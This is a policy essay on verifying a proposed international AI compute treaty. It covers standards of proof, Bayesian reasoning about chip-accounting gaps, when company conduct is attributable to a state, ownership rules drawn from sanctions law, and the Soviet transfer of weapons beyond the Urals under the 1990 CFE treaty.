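The International Atomic Energy Agency looks for "significant quantities" of nuclear material, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a first bomb might need. An AI treaty could similarly count a gap in a state's chip accounting only if it exceeds 20,000 H100-equivalents. That would protect honest states from being accused over small discrepancies, but it would also ignore small projects, which are already the hardest to find.

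### Reasonable grounds

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which conducts inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has lowered the standard of proof rather than shifting the burden. Its members voted in 2018 to let it identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria, and it then set up an Investigation and Identification Team. The team decides whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that a particular party carried out an attack. Commissions of inquiry often use this standard, which requires reliable evidence that would convince a sensible person but doesn't require investigators to exclude every other explanation.

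In April 2020 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah on two days in March 2017, and chlorine on a day in between. Syria had refused to let the team into the country, so the team relied on witnesses, chemical samples, munition fragments and satellite images, and on expert advice about whether this evidence was consistent. In 2023 it reached a similar conclusion about a 2018 chlorine attack on Douma that killed 43 people.

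At one stage, a judge at the Yugoslav tribunal had to find "reasonable grounds" before the court could issue an international arrest warrant. In the Bosnia case, the International Court of Justice gave decisions at that stage no weight because they were not definitive findings. It mentioned the case of Krajišnik, whose judges let a genocide charge go forward at the end of the prosecution's case but acquitted him of it after the full trial because they were satisfied about the acts but not about the intent.

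The OPCW's team had investigated much more thoroughly than a judge does before issuing a warrant, so its conclusions deserve more trust. But another body would have to decide what level of proof justifies a penalty. For an AI inspectorate, reasonable grounds would be a sensible standard for demanding access to a room, but it seems too low for declaring that a government has broken the treaty's central prohibition.

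### The presumption in the MIRI draft

Under Article II.2(a) of the draft by Scher and colleagues, unauthorised AI development beyond the limits in Article IV "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An inspector who proves an unauthorised run of 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the limit, therefore doesn't have to prove what the run was for. The government can't defend itself by claiming another purpose, such as building a better translation program.

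She still has to prove that somebody trained a model, that the training run exceeded the limit on operations and that no authorisation covered it. If she wants to accuse the government of more than failing to prevent the run, she also has to connect the run to the government. One room with 15 H100s is too slow for such a run, so in practice she would have to link that room to at least one other. The presumption doesn't help her prove any of this.

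The presumption may not help with dispersal either, because it refers only to Article IV, and hiding chips in small rooms violates Article V. Suppose inspectors discover 700 covert rooms a week before the training starts. The rooms may breach the duty not to disperse chips, but the draft contains no presumption that they were meant for superintelligence. Article XII, which permits measures up to military attack as a last resort, requires "credible evidence" of activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence. The draft would need a second presumption to cover the rooms, and a fair version would let the government rebut it.

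The existing presumption may also reach too far. Article IV requires advance approval for runs above 10^22 operations, so a run of 2 × 10^22 without approval might count as violating its limits. A university could complete such a run on 15 chips in a little over two weeks. The draft would then arguably presume that a graduate student who forgot to get approval was trying to build superintelligence, and it doesn't specify whether her university could rebut this. Limiting the presumption to runs above the prohibited level would avoid this problem, and negotiators could make the presumption rebuttable for runs only slightly above that level.

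### From 5 per cent to 84

A numerical example helps show how strong the evidence must be. Suppose that before looking at any evidence, the parties think there is a 5 per cent chance that a state is cheating. Inspectors then find a gap in its chip accounts. A gap of that size is ten times as likely if the state is cheating as if it is honest.

Of 1,000 states in this position, on average 50 are cheating and 950 are honest. If such a gap appears for 80 per cent of cheats and 8 per cent of honest states, it appears for 40 cheats and 76 honest states. The chance that a state with a gap is cheating is therefore 40 out of 116, or about 34 per cent. The state is still more likely to be honest, even though the gap is ten times as common among cheats.

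The general rule, due to the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, is easiest to use with odds. A 5 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 19. Evidence that is ten times likelier under cheating multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 19. A second item of the same strength, if it is independent, makes them 100 to 19, or about 84 per cent. The starting suspicion makes a large difference:

| Before the evidence | After one item | After two independent items |
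|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |

A probability of 34 per cent would justify an inspection under the earlier assumption that 20 per cent is enough, but it would not meet a more-likely-than-not standard. A probability of 84 per cent meets that standard but is below Blackstone's 91 per cent, and surely below "fully conclusive". If the parties made findings in 25 cases at 84 per cent, they would expect four of those findings to be wrong.

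The weakest assumption here is that the items of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the state is cheating, learning one does not change the probability of another. Suppose the first item is the gap in the accounts and the second is an intelligence report of hidden rooms. A private smuggler could be responsible for both without the government's knowledge. An honest state with a gap would then be much more likely than other honest states to have hidden rooms. If the report is therefore only twice as likely for a cheating state as for an honest one, it raises the probability of cheating from 34 to 51 per cent, rather than to 84.

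Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification "largely independent", but the three that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) may fail together. If a state has chosen loyal staff and taught them what to say, the absence of whistleblowers and the consistency of the interviews have the same cause. An inspector who counted them as two separate signs of innocence would overstate the evidence in the state's favour.

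Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could presume that non-cooperation, such as refusing to let inspectors in, indicates a real violation, or make it a procedural violation in its own right. A procedural violation needs no inference about cheating, but the presumption depends on how often honest states refuse. Suppose the probability of a violation starts at 34 per cent, and that 90 per cent of cheats would refuse entry and 30 per cent of honest states would too, to protect secrets. A refusal then raises the probability to 61 per cent. If 60 per cent of honest states would refuse, it rises only to 44 per cent.

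This gives the parties a good reason to make inspections tolerable. If inspectors agree to have unrelated equipment covered and to leave their phones outside, fewer honest states have grounds to refuse. In the same example, if only 5 per cent of honest states would still refuse, a refusal raises the probability that the state is cheating to about 90 per cent.

Under the formula for setting standards, very high stakes can remove the need for evidence. If a missed violation is 100 times worse than a false finding, the required probability of a violation falls to about 1 per cent, so the 5 per cent suspicion in the example would be enough on its own. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone might accept that ratio, or a much larger one. But a standard that low would permit action against nearly every state with a lot of chips, and the calculation leaves out the harm that follows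 when states learn that compliance doesn't protect them. A treaty therefore needs to require some minimum of evidence, however high the stakes are estimated to be.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq is the hardest test for rules that make the accused prove its innocence. After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. In November 2002, Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a final chance to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration". False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach. Iraq had to account for the weapons it had once possessed, whether or not inspectors found any.

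There were good reasons for this. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had concealed a biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995. But it had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and kept poor records of it. When Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, compared the documents in early 2003, he found about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. He warned the Security Council not to jump to the conclusion that the missing weapons existed, though he said he couldn't rule it out.

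The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country with access that no inspector of a sovereign state can expect. The group reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles, only a small number of old, abandoned munitions. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

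It was reasonable to start with a strong suspicion that Iraq had weapons. Someone who began at 80 per cent and judged obstruction to be three times as likely if Iraq had weapons as if it did not would have reached 92 per cent. That is above Blackstone's line, but the conclusion that Iraq had weapons would have been wrong. Saddam Hussein had another motive for being evasive, because he wanted Iran to think he might still have them. Anyone who overlooked this motive when estimating how an innocent Iraq would behave would have put too much weight on the obstruction.

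A single source's claims can look like several independent pieces of evidence after passing through several agencies. American claims that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories appeared to have several sources, but a US presidential commission reported in 2005 that they rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up.

Resolution 1441 was accurate in finding that Iraq had failed to account for its weapons. The error was to treat being unable to verify that the weapons were gone as proof that Iraq still had them. It would be tempting to make the same inference from a gap in a country's chip accounts.

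### Protecting a state that is telling the truth

An aggregation rule is especially exposed to the Iraqi problem because it creates a total, and a state may be unable to account for every chip in it. Chips break, companies go bankrupt, and people throw away paperwork. The MIRI draft covers part of this in Article V.7, which counts a broken chip as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. A state that scrapped 5,000 chips without a witness would still have all 5,000 counted in its total, much as Iraq remained answerable for weapons it had blown up.

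The rule gives states a good reason to invite inspectors whenever they destroy chips, but it can't repair records from before the treaty. The parties would do better to agree on a starting balance, with a margin for old losses, and to hold states strictly to account only for what happens afterwards. A state with a covert stock could hide some of it in that margin, but without the margin almost every state would begin the treaty under suspicion.

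The level of proof should also rise with the consequences. On this point the draft is thin. It allows a challenge inspection on "credible information" and protective actions on "credible evidence", and it doesn't define either phrase. The article under which the Executive Council determines that a violation has occurred doesn't mention a standard at all. A country could argue that the draft asks for little more proof before an air strike than before a visit. A treaty could use something like the following scale instead:

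| Decision | Standard | Evidence that might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | An unexplained discrepancy | A gap in the chip accounts |
| Inspect a site | Reasonable grounds | A gap and a credible report of a hidden room |
| Find a breach of a duty to declare | More likely than not | An unregistered room and proof of who supplied it |
| Find that the state ran a forbidden project | A high level of certainty | Training records, and witnesses who do not share a source |

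Some precautions don't require a finding. Article VII.3 requires operators to switch off AI hardware when the technical body can't be sure enough how it is being used, and inspectors then check that it stays off. The article mainly concerns declared clusters, but the parties could extend it to suspicious rooms. Idle chips cost their owner money, but a mistaken shutdown can be reversed with only a few weeks of computing lost, so a low standard of proof is easier to defend.

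The accused state also needs time to answer. Article XI gives it 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. Five days may be enough for a question about one declared data centre, but a health ministry with twenty clinics would struggle to find the invoices for 300 chips in that time, and an inspector might easily mistake disorganisation for guilt. The technical body could grant extensions while the chips are switched off, because the delay would then pose little risk.

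Somebody independent should check where the evidence came from. The draft requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, but does not require either country to show the technical body the raw intelligence behind an accusation. Intelligence agencies would resist sharing it, because that could expose their sources. A small panel of experts with security clearances could at least establish whether five reports came from five people or from one, and tell the Executive Council without naming the sources.

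Even so, the states that decide would be the ones with the most at stake. A small country has no veto, unlike the United States and China, and the draft gives it no right to appeal if those two agree that it is cheating. Blackstone's concern for the innocent would apply mainly to such countries. They would probably also find it hardest to produce good records, and would have good reason to insist on an outside review before signing.

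## Which entities count as the state's

Suppose inspectors have proved that forty rooms, each with 15 H100s, belong to a single project. A cloud company leases all forty. A national ministry owns 30 per cent of the company, a provincial government owns 25 per cent, and private investors own the rest. The ministry says the company's managers split up the chips without telling anyone. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to be involved in the major AI projects of the future, so companies like this one may be common. Baetens (2021) notes that international law generally distinguishes between public and private, and that state-owned companies straddle the two, so it is unclear whether countries could use such companies to get around their obligations.

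Two questions about such a company can have different answers: whether its 600 chips count towards the same total as the ministry's, and whether the state is responsible if splitting the chips broke the treaty. When countries share out a fish stock, a private trawler's catch counts towards its country's quota even though the skipper is not a government official. A chip treaty can likewise count a private company's chips without treating the company as an arm of government.

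The articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, cover when a state is responsible for breaching an obligation and what follows from the breach. They leave it to treaties and other rules to define the obligations. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. An aggregation rule helps define the obligation, while attribution is the separate step of treating somebody's conduct as the state's.

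The commission's commentary adds that several actions or omissions can together amount to one wrongful act. Forty purchases that are each lawful could therefore amount to a single breach, but only if the treaty prohibits the combined total and the state is responsible either for the buyers' actions or for failing to stop them.

Negotiators would cause two problems if they treated the question of which chips count toward a state's total as the same as the question of what the state is responsible for. If a treaty counted only the chips for which the state was responsible, a ministry could reduce its total by transferring chips to a friendly company. If counting a company's chips implied that the government was to blame for how the company used them, governments would contest every count.

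### When a company's act becomes the state's

The articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily. Article 4 covers the state's organs, such as ministries, courts and the army. It also covers provinces and towns, however independent they are under national law. In 1999 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to try to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, while a case was pending. The decision was up to the governor, but the Court said the governor had to act in line with the country's international undertakings. Arizona went ahead with the execution, and the Court later held the United States responsible. A province that hid chips would put its country in breach, even if the national government had no power to command it.

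According to the Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, a company's separate legal personality creates a strong presumption that it is not an organ of the state. Evidence that the company is highly integrated into the structure of the state can rebut the presumption, but state ownership of its shares alone is not enough.

Article 5 covers entities that the law empowers to exercise some governmental authority, though they are not state organs. The state is responsible for their conduct only when they act in that capacity. Suppose a law makes the cloud company the official registrar of AI chips in its province. If the company leaves its own forty rooms off the register, the omission is attributable to the state. Overcharging a hospital for computing time, however, is probably the company's own commercial conduct.

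Under Article 7, the state remains responsible when organs and Article 5 entities exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A ministry therefore can't escape responsibility by blaming a disobedient colonel who filled forty rooms in his official capacity. The International Law Commission quotes the Spanish government's 1898 explanation that there would usually be no practical way to prove whether an agent had acted on orders. A chip inspector would face the same difficulty. But Article 7 does not extend to private companies, so a ministry may still be able to blame a disobedient contractor.

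Contractors come under Article 8, which applies when a person or group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the rule. In a case that the International Law Commission cites, Iran's national oil company had in effect seized a foreign firm's property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure. Other tribunals attributed a company's conduct to the state when they had evidence that the state had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result. Tribunals may also disregard a company's separate legal status if the company is "a mere device or a vehicle for fraud or evasion". This exception could help against a shell company a ministry set up a week before the chips arrived, though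 the inspector would need to prove why it was set up.

Finally, Article 11 applies when a state acknowledges and adopts somebody else's conduct as its own. Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial seizure to Iran, but did attribute the continued occupation after Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities endorsed it and decided to maintain it. A government that discovered a private project in forty rooms and took it over would be in a similar position, though merely expressing pride in the engineers would probably not be enough.

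### Effective control and overall control

Lawyers have disagreed most about how much control Article 8 requires. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support but not, in general, for the contras' abuses. Even the contras' heavy dependence on American help did not show that the United States had directed those abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

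In 1999, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal preferred a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces. To meet this test, Yugoslavia had to help plan and supervise military operations as well as provide money and equipment, but it did not have to control each operation. The International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was trying an individual and needed the test to decide whether the war counted as international.

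In the 2007 Bosnia case, the International Court of Justice returned to the effective control test. It required proof that the state gave instructions or exercised control for each operation in which the violations occurred, rather than for the group's activities in general. It thought the overall control test stretched a state's responsibility too far beyond the state's own conduct.

The difference would matter a lot in the forty-rooms case. Suppose the ministry pays for the company's chips, approves its annual plan and sends an official to its monthly meetings. This might meet the overall control test. Under effective control, the inspector would also have to show that the ministry directed the splitting or the forbidden training run. Even the looser overall control test might not help her, because the Tadić judges designed it for armed groups with a military structure, which a cloud company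 lacks. For other groups, they still required specific instructions or later public approval.

Attribution also adds a second claim to prove. If decision-makers are 84 per cent sure that the rooms formed one project, and 60 per cent sure that the ministry directed it if they did, they are only about 50 per cent sure of both. Even with a strong finding about the rooms, the accusation against the ministry can therefore be as likely to be wrong as right.

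### Steel companies and state banks

Trade lawyers have fought over a similar question because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict subsidies from "a government or any public body". In dispute DS379, China challenged US duties on its steel pipes, tyres and woven sacks. The US Commerce Department had argued that state-owned steel companies were public bodies, largely because the government owned most of their shares. If so, their cheap steel could count as a government subsidy to the pipe makers.

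The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this reasoning in March 2011. It held that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority, and that majority ownership alone does not show this. But it accepted that China's state-owned commercial banks were public bodies. The Commerce Department had more evidence about the banks, including a law that required them to lend under the guidance of the state's industrial policy.

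The United States has objected to this test ever since, because a government can influence a company it owns without passing a law about it. The ruling is still of some use to a chip inspector, because laws and industrial plans are often public while a ministry's emails are not. If a published plan required the cloud company to provide computing for a national AI programme, that would be better evidence than a list of shareholders, though it would not prove that the government told the company to split up its chips.

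### Two owners at 30 and 25 per cent

Counting rules can be much simpler. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blocks the property of people and organisations on its lists. Under its 50 per cent rule, it also treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own half or more of it, even if the company itself is not listed.

The Commerce Department adopted a similar rule for exports, the Affiliates Rule, in September 2025. Until then, a legally separate subsidiary of a company on an export blacklist could generally buy what its parent couldn't. The department suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* expects the rule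 to remain a bargaining tool in talks with China, and notes that the Treasury's rule still applies during the suspension.

Suppose two listed organisations own 30 and 25 per cent of a company, C. Neither has a majority, but the Affiliates Rule adds their stakes together, and the total of 55 per cent is above the threshold. If C owns half of another company, D, the rule covers D as well. Kharon, a firm that sells data on sanctions risk, explains that the calculation resets at each level. Once the rule covers C, it treats all of C's stake in D as belonging to a restricted owner. If the stakes were multiplied along the chain, the two listed organisations would own only 27.5 per cent of D, and the rule would not cover D.

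A treaty could use the same arithmetic to group rooms, starting from ministries, provinces and the armed forces instead of the blacklist. The cloud company's 600 chips would then count together with any others the state owned, and the total would be far above 16 H100-equivalents, however many rooms held them. The inspector would need share registers and sales records, but no evidence about who had given orders.

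The Affiliates Rule also deals sensibly with missing information. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a foreign customer, but can't find out how much, must resolve the doubt, obtain a licence or confirm that an exception applies. A treaty could similarly count a company's chips as the state's if the state was known to own part of the company and the company wouldn't disclose how much.

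However, the 50 per cent threshold encourages structuring. If the province sold 6 per cent of C to a friendly private fund, the public stake would fall to 49 per cent and the rule would no longer cover C, even if the fund voted exactly as the province wished.

### Control without shares

The Affiliates Rule depends on ownership, not control. National Law Review gives board seats and management rights as examples of control that do not trigger the rule by themselves, though exporters should look more closely when they see either.

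A ministry could therefore avoid an ownership test by using a contract, rather than shares, to gain control. A three-year contract could give it exclusive use of a private company's chips, the right to approve the staff and a veto over new customers. The company would own the chips but have little say over how they were used. A large defence contractor with private shareholders may depend on its government almost as heavily.

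A political party can also influence a company without owning shares in it. China's Company Law requires companies to support the activities of Communist Party organisations within them. In many state-owned companies, the board consults the party committee before major decisions. A committee in a private company may have much less power, and its existence doesn't prove that the party chose where to put the chips. But if a committee did order the managers to divide a cluster, the share register wouldn't show it.

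The size of a small stake can also be a misleading guide to a state's influence. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed fund took 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. In 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel without a seat on the board. A rule based on ownership would give more weight to the American stake, although the Chinese one came with a more direct role in management.

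Drafters could add a control test that counts a company's chips as the state's if the state could decide how the company used them. This would cover the exclusive contract and the powerful party committee. But somebody would again have to prove what happened inside the government, which an ownership test was meant to avoid.

A treaty could also include special rules of attribution. *Special Rules of Attribution* points out that Article 55 of the 2001 articles leaves room for them. The treaty could, for example, presume that a company acted for the state if public bodies owned half of it or had exclusive use of its chips, and let the government rebut this with the company's records. The presumption would make it easier to hold the state responsible, but governments would probably resist it because they would have to answer for managers they might not control.

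### Everything within a state's jurisdiction

Most of these disputes no longer affect the count if a treaty covers everything within a state's jurisdiction. The scope clause of the IAEA's 1972 model agreement does this for nuclear material in peaceful use, so a private laboratory's uranium counts the same way as a ministry's.

An AI treaty could copy this clause but should leave out the word "peaceful". The IAEA model allows a state to withdraw nuclear material from inspection for permitted military uses, such as submarine reactors. The same exception in a chip treaty would let a government remove chips from the count by giving them to the army. The Soviet Union tried to reassign its forces in a similar way under a treaty on conventional arms.

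The clause also presupposes that states agree on where each one's jurisdiction ends. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims the island. A duty covering China's "territory" might seem to make Beijing responsible for chips it can't inspect. Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement, modelled on the one under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI treaty would need to specify whose total includes Taiwan's chips, or give Taiwan its own total.

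The MIRI draft also assigns responsibility by jurisdiction. Under Article IV.1, each state agrees not to conduct a training run above the prohibited levels or permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct one. To prove a breach of the first duty, the inspector has to attribute the run to the state. To prove a breach of the second, she can accept that the cloud company acted on its own behalf and ask what the government did about it. A failure by the customs service, the police or the chip regulator is the state's own conduct under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility.

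### The excuse that a firm acted alone

If a treaty prohibited only the state's own conduct, a government could blame a rogue firm for the project and do nothing more. A duty to punish the firm makes this excuse harder to use, because the government must then investigate and prosecute the firm or break the treaty by its own omission. A serious prosecution would also produce contracts and witness statements, and managers facing prison might name the official who gave the order.

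Such a duty does not remove the excuse altogether, because a government that directed the company could still put its managers on trial for show. The treaty could make this harder by letting foreign inspectors see the seized records and interview the managers. But the managers might be too frightened of their government to contradict its account.

Article IX.1(b) of the MIRI draft requires domestic penalties that are proportionate to the violation and severe enough to deter it. Rahman's seven rooms that could match DeepSeek-V3 cost about $6.3 million, so a maximum fine of $100,000 would do little to deter anyone from building them. An inspector can check the size of the fine in a published statute, though she can't check whether prosecutors intend to enforce it.

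However, Article IX requires penalties only for restricted research, not for holding or splitting chips. Restricted research includes new methods of distributed training that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities. An engineer who improved such a method would face a penalty, but the article would not require one for a company that filled forty rooms with chips and used existing software. Article IV requires states to "ban and prohibit" training above the limits, which presumably means passing a law, but it specifies no punishment.

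The drafters could fix this by extending the penalties to Articles IV and V. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires members to criminalize forbidden activities by people and companies on their territory and by their citizens abroad.

### Results and reasonable efforts

Article IV.1 also leaves open what it means to "permit" a training run. On the narrowest reading, a government permits a run only if it knows about the run and lets it happen. On a broader reading, it also permits a run that it missed because it failed to look properly. On the strictest reading, any forbidden run within its jurisdiction would put it in breach, however hard it had tried to prevent one.

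The strictest reading would make this an obligation of result, which a state breaches if it doesn't achieve the outcome. An obligation of conduct requires only appropriate efforts, and the usual standard for those efforts is due diligence. The MIRI draft uses both kinds:

| What the draft requires | Whose conduct the inspector looks at | Kind of obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Not to conduct a prohibited training run (IV.1) | The state's | Result |
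| Not to permit one (IV.1) | A trainer within its jurisdiction, and the state's response | Unclear |
| To ensure that covered clusters are in declared facilities (V.1) | Any holder within its jurisdiction | Result |
| To make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales and aggregation (V.2) | The state's | Due diligence |
| Not to disaggregate, conceal or reassign chips to escape the rules (V.3) | The state's | Result, or possibly purpose |

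The International Court of Justice explained the difference in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It treated the duty to prepare and communicate national climate plans under the Paris Agreement as an obligation of result, because a state has either done so or not. The duty to prevent significant harm to the climate is one of due diligence. The Court said this standard was stringent, and what it requires of a state depends partly on the state's capabilities. A state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, even if those emissions aren't attributable to it, because it is responsible for its own failure to regulate.

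The opinion is not binding and concerns a different subject, but its division would suit a chip treaty quite well. Filing a register of chip clusters every 90 days, as Article V.5 of the draft requires, should be an obligation of result, and so should closing an illegal site once someone has found it. Finding every hidden room should not be, because smugglers could fill seven rooms even while an honest government checked imports and followed up every tip, and it would be harsh to treat that government like one that had ordered the project.

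Due diligence has a serious weakness when the state is the suspect, because the government knows what warnings it received and which investigations it stopped, while the inspector sees mainly laws, budgets and press releases. The government can pass a strong statute and open an office while making sure nobody visits the forty rooms. A treaty could therefore require specific steps whose absence is easy to establish, such as keeping import records, inspecting a set number of small sites and answering every credible report within a month. The standard could also be higher for a country with a large intelligence service than for one with only a few customs officers.

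Article IV.2(g) of the draft usefully requires a state that discovers a run above the limits to report it to the technical body and halt it. The draft doesn't specify whether a prompt report excuses an earlier failure to prevent the run. It would be sensible to reduce the consequences somewhat for a state that reports promptly, because an honest government might otherwise fear that reporting a smuggler would mean admitting its own breach.

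Article V.3 forbids "Parties" to disaggregate chips but, unlike Article IV.1, does not mention other entities within their jurisdiction. If the cloud company broke up a hall of 600 chips on its own initiative, an inspector could invoke this ban only if she could attribute the company's action to the state. Otherwise, she would have to rely on the state's general duty to locate and consolidate its clusters. Adding "or permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so" to Article V.3 would fix most of the problem.

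### One building and a subsidiary abroad

In a hypothetical case, three organisations share a building. A military university has 15 H100s on the second floor, a private contractor has 12 on the third, and a cloud company owned by the province has 15 in the basement. The cloud company has another 29 rooms with 15 chips each elsewhere in the province. Its subsidiary, registered in a second country, rents 500 H100s from a data centre in a third.

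| Holder | Whose national total | Is its conduct the state's? |
|---|---|---|
| Military university | The home state's | Yes, if it belongs to the armed forces |
| Provincial cloud company | The home state's | Only if it uses public powers or follows the state's instructions, direction or control |
| Private contractor | The home state's | Only if it follows the state's instructions, direction or control |
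| Subsidiary | That of the country with the data centre | Only if the home state directs or controls what it does |

Under the MIRI draft, the building should be a covered cluster because it contains 42 H100-equivalents in one place, whoever owns them. Kharon explains that a shared address does not by itself bring a company under the Affiliates Rule, although it may be a reason for suspicion. The location-based rule is better here because none of the three organisations has more than 15 chips in the building. The state must ensure that the cluster is in a declared facility, and an inspector can report a breach without working out which organisation was in charge.

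The state's responsibility is clearest for the university. If the university belongs to the armed forces, its official conduct is the state's even when its president ignores orders. But Article VII.5 of the draft allows inspectors less physical access to facilities that are sensitive for national security, so the university may also be the holder whose conduct is hardest to observe.

The cloud company's other 29 rooms hold 435 chips. If the treaty sets a national total for small sites, these chips count towards it regardless of how much of the company the province owns. If the treaty sets only a limit per site, ownership matters more, because a rule that groups chips by owner would count the rooms as one large holding. To decide whether the state is responsible, the inspector might look for a provincial law or plan that gave the company a public function, and for an instruction about the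 rooms. The province is an organ of the state, so an order from its governor would be enough to make the state responsible, even if the national government never knew about it.

Whether a training run by the contractor counts as the state's can depend on the wording of the contract. If the university's contract ordered a forbidden training run, the run would be the state's. Suppose instead that the university hires the contractor to run a weather model, and the contractor secretly uses its chips for the forbidden run. The International Law Commission explains that a state giving lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The run would then be the contractor's own, though the government might still have permitted it by failing to supervise.

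The subsidiary is the hardest case, because national totals don't combine the chips a company has in different countries. At the speed assumed for the draft's 16-chip limit, 500 H100s would complete 10^24 operations in about 23 days. The home state might say that the subsidiary was outside its jurisdiction, the country of registration might say that there were no chips on its soil, and the host country might say that it had only rented out a building. A developer could also use a few hundred chips in each of several countries and stay within every national total.

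The International Law Commission recognises that the same conduct may be attributable to several states at once, so one state's involvement doesn't excuse another. Scher and colleagues also anticipate this problem for restricted research, and their Article VIII.4 forbids states to assist prohibited research by hosting it, funding it or supplying controlled chips. In their example, a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and each state is responsible for stopping the part within its jurisdiction.

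The draft should say the same about training. If the host country is a party to the treaty, the data centre should be declared, and inspectors there have a good chance of noticing the run. If it isn't, inspectors may have no access. The home state's duty would then need to cover companies under its control anywhere, as in the IAEA's scope clause, and inspectors would have to prove that control from the subsidiary's contracts and payments.

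## A state that reassigned its forces: the Soviet Union and the 1990 conventional arms treaty

In 1990 the Soviet Union tried to lower its total under a new arms treaty by transferring weapons from its army to its navy. The 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris on 19 November that year. The treaty was meant to end the large Soviet advantage in tanks and guns in Europe.

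The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993) contains the official text. It limits five categories of weapon in an area that runs from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, which leaves out the Asian part of the Soviet Union. Each alliance had the same limits. A history of the treaty on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, gives the holdings that the Soviet Union declared at signature:

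| Category | Limit for each alliance | Soviet Union alone, November 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 20,694 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 29,348 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,828 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 6,445 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,330 |

The Soviet Union therefore had more tanks in the area than its whole alliance could keep. The treaty also capped how many tanks any one country could hold, and the Soviet share came to 13,150. Lower limits applied in smaller zones, so that neither side could mass its forces in central Europe.

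### The counting rule and its exceptions

Article III is the treaty's aggregation rule. Every weapon in the five categories counts if it is inside the area, except for those that are:

- still in manufacture
- in use only for research and development
- part of a historical collection
- out of service and awaiting disposal
- awaiting export
- armoured vehicles or multi-purpose attack helicopters belonging to internal security forces
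- crossing the area within seven days on the way to somewhere else.

Of the four kinds of rule that an AI treaty could use, this rule is closest to a national total, although it covers only part of Soviet territory. A tank counts whichever ministry or service holds it, unless an exception applies, and none of the exceptions mentions the navy.

A state can use an exception only "in a manner consistent with" its normal practices. This lets the other parties challenge a suspicious claim by comparing it with the state's past behaviour, without proving a motive. Czechoslovakia soon tested the wording by announcing plans to export some 5,560 items, including about 300 tanks for Syria. The exports would have greatly reduced the number of weapons it had to destroy, and other parties, including the United States, questioned whether sales on that scale were normal.

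### 57,300 weapons beyond the Urals

Between about January 1989 and the signing, the Soviet Union moved some 57,300 pieces of equipment out of the treaty area, by its own count. A US Senate committee report, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, lists 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured vehicles and 25,000 pieces of artillery. About 36,500 pieces of the equipment went into storage and the rest to military units.

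The Soviet government gave several explanations. Mikhail Gorbachev had announced troop withdrawals at the United Nations in December 1988, eastern European governments wanted Soviet forces to leave, and there was too little storage space west of the Urals. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) accepts that such withdrawals were part of the reason, but adds that the Soviet military wanted to avoid destroying the weapons.

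Whatever the motive, the treaty's text allowed the move. Article III counts only equipment inside the treaty's area, and each state's required reductions were based on its holdings at signature. In March 1991 the British foreign office minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the stockpile was a cause for concern but "not illegal under the treaty" (Hansard, 1991). US officials had predicted that the Soviet Union would have to destroy about 100,000 items, but the treaty required it to reduce its holdings by only about 23,000.

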